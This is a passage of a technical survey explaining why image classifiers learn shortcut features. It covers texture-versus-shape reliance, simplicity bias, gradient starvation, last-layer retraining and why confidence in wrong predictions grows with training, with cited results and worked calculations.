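The background results have been disputed less than the claim that networks prefer texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. First, the "texture" also carries color and small pieces of shape, such as the outlines of individual bottles. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, so it covers more of the image than the shape does. Third, the human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

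Direct evidence supports the second objection. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the textured backgrounds of cue-conflict images with white and then gradually restored them. A ResNet-50's texture preference rose linearly with the amount of background restored. Geirhos and colleagues had run a related control in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette. They found a weaker texture preference in the networks there, too, but considered those images harder to interpret. On the third objection, they had told another group of people to ignore shape and click on the texture, and these people still often chose the shape. The icons were the same, however, so they could still have influenced the choices.

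Burgert and colleagues propose removing one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They took 800 ImageNet photos from the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall outline. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes color. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the images. These are some of the results, as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photos:

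| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |

DeiT is a vision transformer, a network that compares patches from across the image. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

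The 6 × 6 result is good evidence against a pure texture account. Shuffling leaves the surface pattern inside each piece intact, so a network that needed only texture should have coped much better than 27.6%. (The shuffle also creates artificial seams, which may account for some of the loss.)

The smoothing result is weaker. Burgert and colleagues measured that the filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. They acknowledge that their edits reduce cues but don't eliminate them. They also chose most of the photos because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, and in such photos the cues probably agree.

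Even a test that removes a cue completely could miss a dominant shortcut. In the two-part example, deleting the background lowers a majority image's score from +6 to +1. The image is still classified correctly, so accuracy under suppression would be 100%. Reversing the background lowers the score to −4, which is a confident error. The suppression test would reveal the shortcut only through the drop in probability from 99.8% to 73.1%. Burgert and colleagues used probabilities only to count a prediction as correct when the true category received more than 0.5.

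*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explicitly distinguishes cue-conflict tests, which measure which cue determines the prediction when the two disagree, from suppression tests, which measure how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. Cue-conflict tests matter more for minority-group errors, because a minority image contains both cues and they disagree. The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would call much of the same information local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies more on small local patterns than on the whole outline.

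Kim and colleagues criticize both methods. They argue that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for low-level texture, and that the cue-conflict images are too ambiguous to measure a preference. When they asked people to identify the textures in those images, agreement between participants was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. They also object to reporting only the ratio of shape to texture answers, since a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%.

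Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images from 20 categories and presents shape and texture in separate images. It scores how high the correct label ranks among all the network's labels. On this measure a ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But Kim and colleagues chose ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture, so the neutral score partly depends on that choice. And because the two cues never appear together, the score can't show which cue the network would follow if they conflicted.

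### Where current networks stand

Newer training methods have made networks less dependent on any single cue. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, modern training more than doubled the accuracy that a ResNet-50 retained under the 6 × 6 shuffle, with no change in architecture. The improvement isn't universal, since two other CNNs, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, retained only 24.0% and 21.7%. Xiao and colleagues found a similar trend in the networks of 2020, where more accurate networks extracted more information from backgrounds but lost less accuracy when the background was misleading.

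*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested standard vision networks on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and found that they still relied mostly on texture. Adding guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves, with or without their labels, rely on shape much more than traditional CNNs do, although the balance varies widely between object categories. Models that connect images with text also tend to rely more on shape than texture, and *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the wording of a prompt can shift this balance.

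The preferred cue also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 networks trained on everyday photos depended most on shape, those trained on satellite and aerial images were the most sensitive to loss of texture, and those trained on medical images were often the most sensitive to loss of color. A network that does well on cue-conflict images of cats and elephants may therefore still rely on a different shortcut when classifying medical images.

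## Why is the shortcut learned first, and why does learning of other features slow down?

Image classifiers are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of images and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch fastest. Networks trained this way tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. If the shortcut is simpler than the core feature, the network usually learns it first. Most training images then have a low loss, so there is little loss left to drive the network to learn other features.

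### Features of graded simplicity

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses artificial data built from blocks and defines a feature as simpler if it needs fewer cut-offs to separate the classes. In a linear block, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1, so one cut-off separates them. In a *k-slab* block, the classes alternate over *k* regions of the line, so separating them takes *k* − 1 cut-offs.

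"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" uses a dataset with 50 features per example, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. One feature is linear, so a single threshold separates the two classes. The other 49 have five slabs, meaning that the classes alternate across five ranges of the feature's values. In an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, each example is a handwritten digit placed above a photo, always a zero above a car or a one above a truck.

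To find out which features the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with random draws, which broke its link to the label. Randomizing the linear feature left the networks unable to tell the classes apart, while randomizing all 49 slab features at once hardly changed the logits. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, also used only the digit on MNIST-CIFAR. A network trained on the photos alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photos were not too hard to learn.

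Because the logits are unchanged, the classifier gives a zero above a truck about the same probability of being a "car" image as a zero above a car, even though half of the picture contradicts the label. Shah and colleagues list this among the pitfalls of simplicity bias, and report that averaging separately trained networks did not make them use the complex features.

The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, a classifier could reach only 95% accuracy using the linear feature, but 100% using any of the seven-slab features. Small networks scored 94–95% on new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when the linear feature was randomized. When trained without the linear feature, the same networks reached 100% with the same amount of data.

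The artificial data and Waterbirds share the 95% figure but differ in their remaining examples. In the artificial data, the linear feature of the noisy examples is close to zero and therefore uninformative. In a minority image from Waterbirds, the background clearly indicates the wrong label, so the loss is much higher and pushes the network more strongly to change.

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many noise inputs. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature are at least roughly √*d* times as large as those on the slab feature, where *d* is the number of inputs. The slab weights have barely moved from their random starting values, yet the test error is close to zero. This holds even if the slab feature separates the classes by a much wider gap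 than the linear feature does.

The proof assumes that only the first layer is trained and that the loss is the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example's margin is large enough. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so we can't use the theorem to predict how large the scores of an ordinary classifier become.

### When do majority and minority images separate?

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, calculate how fast each feature grows. They treat an image as the sum of a core vector, a shortcut vector and noise, and analyze a two-layer network trained with squared loss. For the first training steps such a network is almost linear, and the two contributions to its output grow in proportion to

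core: *n*(class) × ‖core vector‖²

shortcut: [*n*(class, with shortcut) − *n*(other class, with shortcut)] × ‖shortcut vector‖²

where *n* counts training images and ‖·‖ is a vector's length, which represents the strength of the feature.

The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds. A land background appears with 3,498 of them and with 56 waterbirds, a difference of 3,442. Because 3,442 is close to 3,682, the network learns the background faster than the bird if the background's vector is just 3% longer than the bird's. For waterbirds, the corresponding numbers are 873 and 1,113, and the water background's vector needs to be 13% longer. To be learned first, a background must therefore be a stronger signal than the bird as well as common.

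A more recent analysis, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), derives a similar condition. The classifier learns the shortcut faster at first if the shortcut's strength times (2*α* − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength, where *α* is how often the shortcut matches the label. If it matches 95% of the time, the shortcut has to be about 11% stronger than the core feature to be learned faster.

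The shortcut raises the scores of majority images and lowers those of minority images, so the two groups' scores diverge. Yang and colleagues prove that nearly all majority and minority training images of a class can be told apart by the network's output early in training if the majority group is much larger and the shortcut is strong enough relative to the noise.

They then checked this on real networks. On colored digits, the color determined almost all of a small network's output during the first two passes through the data. They also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on nine broad ImageNet classes. By the eighth pass, the insect photos had split into two clusters with a large gap in confidence between them, and one cluster mostly showed green leaves. The network still relied on the leaves at the end of training.

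A second theorem covers the end of this early phase. It depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio *R*, which is how much the feature varies between images divided by its strength. On majority images, the core feature contributes at most about

√2 × *R*(shortcut) / *R*(core)

to the output, on a scale where the two labels are +1 and −1. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core contributes no more than about 0.14. The shortcut dominates if its ratio is far below both 1 and the core feature's ratio, and if minority images are rare. A flat color meets this condition easily. Birds vary in species, pose and size, so they probably have a high ratio, but backgrounds vary too.

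Squared loss pulls the output towards +1 or −1 and penalizes overshooting. Like the hinge-loss theorem, this result is about which feature dominates, not how extreme the probabilities become.

### The falling weight of a correctly classified image

With cross-entropy, learning slows down for a reason that can be worked out by hand. The loss on one image with margin *m* is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), and its slope is −(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the true label. When a training step adjusts a weight anywhere in the network, the image's influence on that adjustment is (1 − *p*) times the effect of the weight on the margin. The factor 1 − *p* therefore acts as the image's own weight in training:

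| Margin | Probability of the true label | Training weight (1 − *p*) | Compared with margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.982 | 2 times as much |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | the same |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.119 | 4 times less |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 28 times less |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 200 times less |

An untrained network gives most images a margin near 0. In the earlier worked example, training raises a majority image's margin to +6, with 5 of those points coming from the background. The bird is as informative as before, but the image now has 200 times less influence on what the network learns about birds than it had at the start of training.

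Minority images counteract this effect. At −4 their weight is nearly 1, and only the core feature can help classify them in a way that generalizes to new images. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates how the two effects balance. Let *λ* be the share of training images in which the shortcut matches the label. A network that has learned the shortcut optimally, and nothing else, gives the shortcut's label a logit of log(*λ*/(1 − *λ*)), which corresponds to a probability of *λ*.

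Majority images then have a weight of 1 − *λ* and make up a share *λ* of the data. Minority images have a weight of *λ* and make up a share 1 − *λ*. Each group contributes *λ*(1 − *λ*) to the signal for the core feature, for a total of 2*λ*(1 − *λ*). Without the shortcut, every image would have a weight of 0.5, so the signal shrinks by a factor of 4*λ*(1 − *λ*):

| Share of images where the shortcut matches | Remaining signal for the core feature |
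|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

When the shortcut matches the label in 95% of training images, the core feature is learned about five times more slowly, and half of the remaining signal comes from the 5% of images in the minority groups. When it matches in 100%, there are no minority-group images, and the signal tends to zero as the network's predictions approach certainty.

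This calculation starts from a network that has already learned the shortcut, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a two-layer network from its random start. In their data, the core feature is whether two inputs differ. This determines the label, so neither input is informative alone. A third input is the shortcut. They prove that the network's reliance on the shortcut first grows exponentially. Large margins on majority examples then slow all further learning and keep the core feature suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group, even when there is enough data for the network to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent.

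Their proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With a constant share, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature without losing the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues saw the same in experiments with a 99% match, but they gave the network an endless supply of new examples. An ordinary network sees the same few minority images repeatedly and can memorize them instead of learning the core feature.

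### The gradient starvation theorem

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turn this slowdown into a formal statement about where training ends. They define features mathematically, as independent directions in the network's response to the training set, each with a strength *s*. Let *z\_j*\* be how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

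d*z\_j*\* / d(*s\_i*²) < 0

Making feature *i* stronger in the data makes the trained network respond more weakly to feature *j*, even though feature *j* has not changed.

Their theorem states that this happens with two features if feature 1 is stronger than feature 2 and the two are slightly coupled. In the case they analyze, there are two blocks of examples, and each feature mainly serves one block. The coupling means that feature 1 also adds a little to the margins of the second block. Strengthening feature 1 raises those margins, cross-entropy gives the second block less weight, and feature 2 receives less signal. (The first block has an opposite effect on feature 2, but a smaller one, because feature 1 has already raised its margins further.)

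The theorem assumes two classes, weak coupling and a small penalty on large weights. It also assumes a *linearized* network, one so wide that its weights barely move during training and its output is nearly a linear function of them. Such a network's features are fixed from the start, and training changes only how strongly the output depends on each. The theorem can therefore explain why a network relies too little on a bird feature it already has, but not why a network might fail to develop one.

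Pezeshki and colleagues found the same effect in a small experiment with an ordinary two-layer network. They trained it on points in a plane whose two classes a straight line couldn't quite separate, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line fit through a narrow gap between the classes, the network learned that line and ignored the vertical coordinate. It was very confident, although the boundary ran close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer didn't restore the curved boundary.

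### Is the core feature missing or underweighted?

If starvation were complete, a trained network would contain no usable information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with *last-layer retraining*. They trained a network with ERM, froze everything except the final linear layer, and fitted a new final layer on a small held-out set with the same number of images from each group. The new layer can only reweight features the network already computes.

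| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |

The core features were evidently present, but the original last layer gave them too little weight. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that even group DRO, which trains with group labels, learns these features little better than ERM does. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 68.8% for ERM. After last-layer retraining, group DRO had 90.0% and ERM had 91.1%. Across their six image and text datasets, none of the special training methods beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer.

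However, the Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have had good bird features before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest this too. A pretrained network fine-tuned without any minority-group images classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly, but about 94% when the same birds appeared on plain grey.

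They therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit on top matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier could recover the core feature from the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit matched in 100% of them, the original networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. The new classifier could still recover the core feature if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it was a car or truck.

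These results fit the table of remaining signals. A network can learn the feature from even 4% of the normal signal if it trains for long enough. Starvation is nearly complete only when no training image contradicts the shortcut and the core feature is much harder to learn.

Last-layer retraining works less well when the shortcut is texture. Retraining the last layer on the ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles raised the share of shape choices on cue-conflict images from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the repainted pictures gives 81%. Much of the difference must therefore lie in the earlier layers.

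*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks can learn the neglected features if they are kept from relying on the easy ones. After each round of training, its method identifies the dominant directions in the network's weights and prevents the next round from using them. In a difficult test case, this was enough to make networks learn complex features without any task-specific information.

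### Does the shortcut always come first?

Qiu and colleagues found cases where the order is less clear. They trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In a *parity* task, the feature is the product of several of these inputs, and no smaller subset of them is informative. The initial training signal for a parity shrinks by a factor of about √*n* with each additional input in the product, where *n* is the total number of inputs. A shortcut that multiplies four inputs therefore has a much stronger initial signal than a core feature that multiplies ten, and the network learns the shortcut first and the core feature later.

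In a *staircase* task, the feature is built up from terms of increasing length, and learning the short terms helps the network learn the long ones. On this task, the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. The shortcut still slowed the learning of the core feature, even when the shortcut was almost as complex as the core feature. Qiu and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks, including Waterbirds, don't reveal such cases because their shortcuts are much simpler than their core features.

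In both tasks, the two features ended up in largely separate sets of neurons, and the shortcut neurons kept their large weights after the network had learned the core feature. This explains how last-layer retraining can work: it can reduce the weights on the shortcut neurons without disturbing the core-feature neurons.

The training algorithm may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. On the same kind of artificial data, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam, a widely used alternative to SGD, learned the core feature better and relied less on the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues saw no such benefit from Adam in their two-coordinate task. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that small random batches favor core features, while using the full dataset at every step favors shortcuts. Yet LaBonte and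 Muthukumar prove that training favors the shortcut even with random batches, although their batches are large.

The amount of training data can also change which feature a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) compares learning to compressing the labels into the shortest possible description. A simple rule is short, but the description must also list each exception. A shortcut that works 95% of the time leaves 50 exceptions among 1,000 images and 5,000 among 100,000, so with enough data, a more complex rule with fewer exceptions gives a shorter total description. Networks trained on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the order this account predicts.

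*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several definitions of "simple" that are not equivalent, such as how rapidly a function varies or how many linear pieces it has. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before more intricate statistics, but adds that networks may actually prefer patterns that occur often. Shah and colleagues' data can't rule this out, because a five-slab feature spreads its examples over more regions than a linear one, so the more complex feature also has fewer examples in each region.

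### How much confidence does this predict?

Qiu and colleagues' model also gives a probability for the wrong label. It scores images with the same two-part sum as the worked example. For any given core part, their loss formula determines the best shortcut part. With a shortcut that matches 95% of the time, it gives:

| Core part | Best shortcut part | Minority margin | Prediction on minority images |
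|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | −2.94 | wrong, 95.0% confident |
| 0.5 | 2.52 | −2.02 | wrong, 88.3% confident |
| 1 | 2.17 | −1.17 | wrong, 76.4% confident |
| 2 | 1.75 | +0.25 | correct, 56.3% confident |

Confidence in the wrong label starts at the training frequency and falls as the network learns the core feature. In the worked example, a core part of 1 and a shortcut part of 5 gave 98.2% confidence. With the same core part, this model would stop at 76.4%, because a larger shortcut part would raise the loss on the minority training images more than it lowered the loss on the majority. Slow learning of the core feature can therefore keep confidence near 95%, but can't push it higher.

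Real networks do become more confident than the training frequencies justify. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits whose color matched the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other. They then tested it on images with the digits removed, leaving only a color that usually indicated the wrong label. The network was right on 9.4% of these images, and the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.00. A classifier that relied on color and matched the training frequencies would have been only about 85% confident. The test images were unusual, though, since every training image contained a digit.

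## Why does confidence keep rising after every training image is classified correctly?

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the 95% limit on confidence holds only while the classifier gets minority training images wrong. An overparameterized network, one large enough to fit every training example exactly, can exceed this limit by memorizing the minority images. Once it classifies every training image correctly, larger scores lower the loss on all of them.

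### A loss with no lowest point

Multiplying all the weights in a network's last layer by the same factor multiplies every margin by that factor. The predicted labels stay the same, but the probabilities become more extreme. In the worked example, the majority image scores +6 and the minority image −4. If the first is a training image and the second is new, scaling has these effects:

| Factor | Training image: margin | Training image: loss | New minority image: margin | Confidence in the wrong label |
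|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 0.0025 | −4 | 98.2% |
| 2 | +12 | 0.0000061 | −8 | 99.97% |
| 3 | +18 | 0.000000015 | −12 | 99.9994% |

The loss on the new image rises from about 4 to about 12, but this doesn't affect training because the image isn't in the training set.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite weights if the data are *linearly separable*. Data are linearly separable if a linear classifier with some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Adding a small multiple of those weights to the current weights raises every training margin, which lowers every loss, so the slope of the loss is never zero. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate brings the slope ever closer to zero, which requires the weights to grow without limit.

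### Why the growth is logarithmic

The weights grow very slowly, because correctly classified images have less influence on training as their margins increase. Let *g* be the smallest margin of any training image. When *g* is large, that image's training weight, 1 − *p*, is about e^(−*g*), so each step raises *g* by an amount proportional to e^(−*g*). This means *g* grows like log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps, because log *t* rises by about 1/*t* per step and 1/*t* equals e^(−log *t*). If the constant of proportionality is 1, raising the margin from 6 to 7 takes about 700 steps, and raising it from 12 to 13 takes about 280,000.

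The theorem of Soudry and colleagues states that the weights after *t* steps are

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + *ρ*(*t*)

where *ŵ* is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It points in the same direction as the *max-margin classifier*, which has the largest possible smallest training margin for weights of a fixed length. The remainder *ρ*(*t*) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates and the weights converge to the direction of *ŵ*. This direction can depend heavily on the shortcut, because a strong cue produces large margins with small weights.

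The direction depends on the examples with the smallest margins. If one example has a margin of 1 under *ŵ* and another has a margin of 2, then when the first reaches a margin of 10, the second is at 20 and has about 1/22,000 as much influence on the next step.

The theorem covers gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, and Soudry and colleagues also prove a version for more than two classes. In their experiments, adding momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) or using random batches led to the same direction, but Adam led to a different one. The scores must still grow under any algorithm that drives the training loss to zero, because cross-entropy approaches zero only as the margins approach infinity.

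### The consequence for a wrong prediction

Suppose a new image has a margin of −*a* under *ŵ*, where *a* is positive, so the limiting classifier gets it wrong. After *t* steps its margin is about −*a* log *t*. Putting this into the softmax formula gives

probability of the true label ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(*a* log *t*)) = 1 / (1 + *t*^*a*)

To apply this to the worked example, we divide its scores by 6 so that the smallest training margin is 1. The minority image then has a margin of −2/3. The table adds a second new image that is only just on the wrong side of the boundary:

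| Image | Margin under *ŵ* | Probability of the true label, *t* = 1,000 | Probability of the true label, *t* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image with the smallest margin | +1 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| New minority image | −2/3 | 1% | 0.01% |
| New image near the boundary | −0.1 | 33% | 20% |

The original scores of +6 and −4 correspond to *t* = 403. The image near the boundary shows that long training doesn't make the classifier extremely confident in every error. Its confidence in an error depends on how far the misclassified image is on the wrong side of the boundary, compared with how far the training images closest to the boundary are on the right side.

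These figures ignore constants, so *t* can't be read as a number of training steps for a real network. The remainder *ρ*(*t*) multiplies the odds by a roughly fixed factor, and the learning rate matters too. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) gives a lower bound on the growth in the max-margin direction:

[log *t* + log(*ηγ*²/2)] / *γ*

where *η* is the learning rate and *γ* is the largest smallest-margin that weights of length 1 can achieve. Reducing the learning rate tenfold therefore means that it takes ten times as many steps to reach the same bound. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a *γ* of 0.1, the bound only rises above zero after 200,000 steps.

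### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The linear theorem applies to the last layer of a network if the features feeding into it have stopped changing. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to networks in which all layers are still training. The network must be *homogeneous*, meaning that multiplying all its weights by *c* multiplies its output by *c*^*L* for some fixed *L*. Many standard networks have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), and *L* is then the number of layers. For example, doubling all the weights in a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its logits by eight.

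Lyu and Li study training after the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training image is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the smallest margin, divided by the appropriate power of the weights' length, never decreases. The weights grow like (log *t*)^(1/*L*), so the logits again grow like log *t*. Any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but, unlike in the linear case, need not have the largest margin overall.

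They also trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, with and without bias terms. In both cases the margin relative to the weights kept growing, but very slowly. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the training loss dropped below 10^−800 after 9,000 passes through the data, which corresponds to a margin of more than 1,800. The margin therefore usually grows slowly because the training signal shrinks, even though the network could produce far larger scores.

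### Test loss rises while accuracy improves

If confidence in wrong predictions keeps growing, the average loss on new images can rise even while the number of errors falls. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. After the learning rate dropped at the 250th pass through the training images, the test loss fell and then rose again, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The paper concludes that such networks overfit in the probabilities they assign rather than in the labels they predict.

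Soudry and colleagues followed a convolutional network for much longer on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, without any penalty on large weights:

| Passes through the data | Length of the last layer's weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
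| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Training 80 times as long doubled the length of the last layer's weights. Dividing the validation loss by the validation error gives a rough idea of how confident the errors were. This ratio rose from about 4 to about 13, though it overstates the average loss per error because correct predictions also contribute to the loss. A loss of 13 on an error would mean that the classifier gave the true label a probability of about two in a million.

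Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured the loss separately for test images it classified correctly and those it got wrong. After the 150th pass through the training data, the average loss kept falling on the correctly classified images and rose on the misclassified ones. Part of that rise could have occurred because the network corrected its milder errors, leaving the worst ones in the average. But that can't explain why the loss also rose over the whole test set, which contains the same images throughout.

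Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks without weight decay, mostly on arithmetic problems. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the weight updates pointed largely in a direction that scales up the logits without changing the predictions. Removing this component from each update made the networks generalize to new problems much sooner. The growth in scale was therefore not needed for learning, and it delayed generalization in these tasks.

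None of these experiments reports results for minority images separately. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports minority-group results for a linear classifier on artificial data, with a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time. The training loss fell to around 10^−9, equivalent to a margin of about 21. The classifier was right on about 90% of new examples in the majority group and about 30% in the minority group. The loss was also higher in the minority group, but some of that difference reflects the larger number of errors, so it doesn't show how confident each error was.

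### What keeps the scores finite in practice

Training usually stops long before the weights reach their limiting direction. The difference between the current direction and the limit shrinks like 1/log *t* for almost all datasets, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference on Waterbirds and CelebA by retraining only the last layer on held-out images. After ten times the usual number of steps, the weights had still not converged to the max-margin direction. The formula with *t*^*a* therefore describes a trend but can't predict the exact probabilities of a classifier trained for the usual time.

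Stopping training early can make probabilities more accurate. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyzes linear classifiers that have enough weights to fit every training label, when the labels are partly random. With a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. If training continues forever, the expected loss on new examples becomes infinite and the probabilities remain wrong by at least a fixed amount. However, choosing the stopping time in the paper's theorem requires knowing the true weights.

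The best time to stop training depends on what the user wants. Mukhoti and colleagues found that stopping their CIFAR-10 network when its confidence best matched its accuracy led to significantly more test errors. Soudry and colleagues recommend using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop. This suits someone who needs only a label, but it can select a later version of the network that is more confident in its remaining errors.

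Even ideal early stopping could leave a classifier very confident in its minority errors, because it can only remove confidence beyond what the training frequencies justify. For a waterbird on land, the background frequencies alone justify 98.4% confidence in the wrong class.

*Weight decay* has a similar effect to early stopping. It adds a penalty, commonly *λ*/2 times the squared length of the weights, so at some point further growth would increase the penalty more than it reduces the training loss. Wu and colleagues show that stopping after *t* steps and training fully with *λ* = 1/(*ηt*) give weight vectors that are at most 45 degrees apart and whose lengths differ by a factor of less than 3.5.

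A simplified calculation shows how strong the penalty must be. Suppose that the direction of the weights is fixed, every training image has the same margin, and that margin equals the length of the weights. The penalized loss is then lowest where 1/(1 + e^*g*) = *λg*, with *g* again the training margin:

| Penalty *λ* | Training margin | Margin of the new minority image | Confidence in the wrong label |
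|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | −4.8 | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | −2.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 57% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, still leaves 90% confidence in the wrong answer. The penalties in the table span a factor of 10,000, the same ratio as between the weight decays Jones and colleagues used for their ERM and group DRO networks on Waterbirds. Guo and colleagues found that raising weight decay past the setting with the best accuracy kept improving the match between confidence and accuracy, so a penalty tuned only for accuracy tends to be too weak for the best match.

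Computer arithmetic also limits how far confidence can rise. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 2^−23 to 1 gives exactly 1, so in a two-class softmax the true label's probability rounds to 1 at a margin of about 16. Prieto and colleagues show that much of the training signal then becomes zero. This limit is too high to prevent confident errors, because at a training margin of 16 the minority image would have a margin of about −10.6, which gives the wrong label a probability of more than 99.99%.

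### High confidence far from the training data

Networks can also be overconfident even if their weights are small and stay fixed. Many image networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The network is a linear function far enough from the origin, so the differences between its logits grow in proportion to the input.

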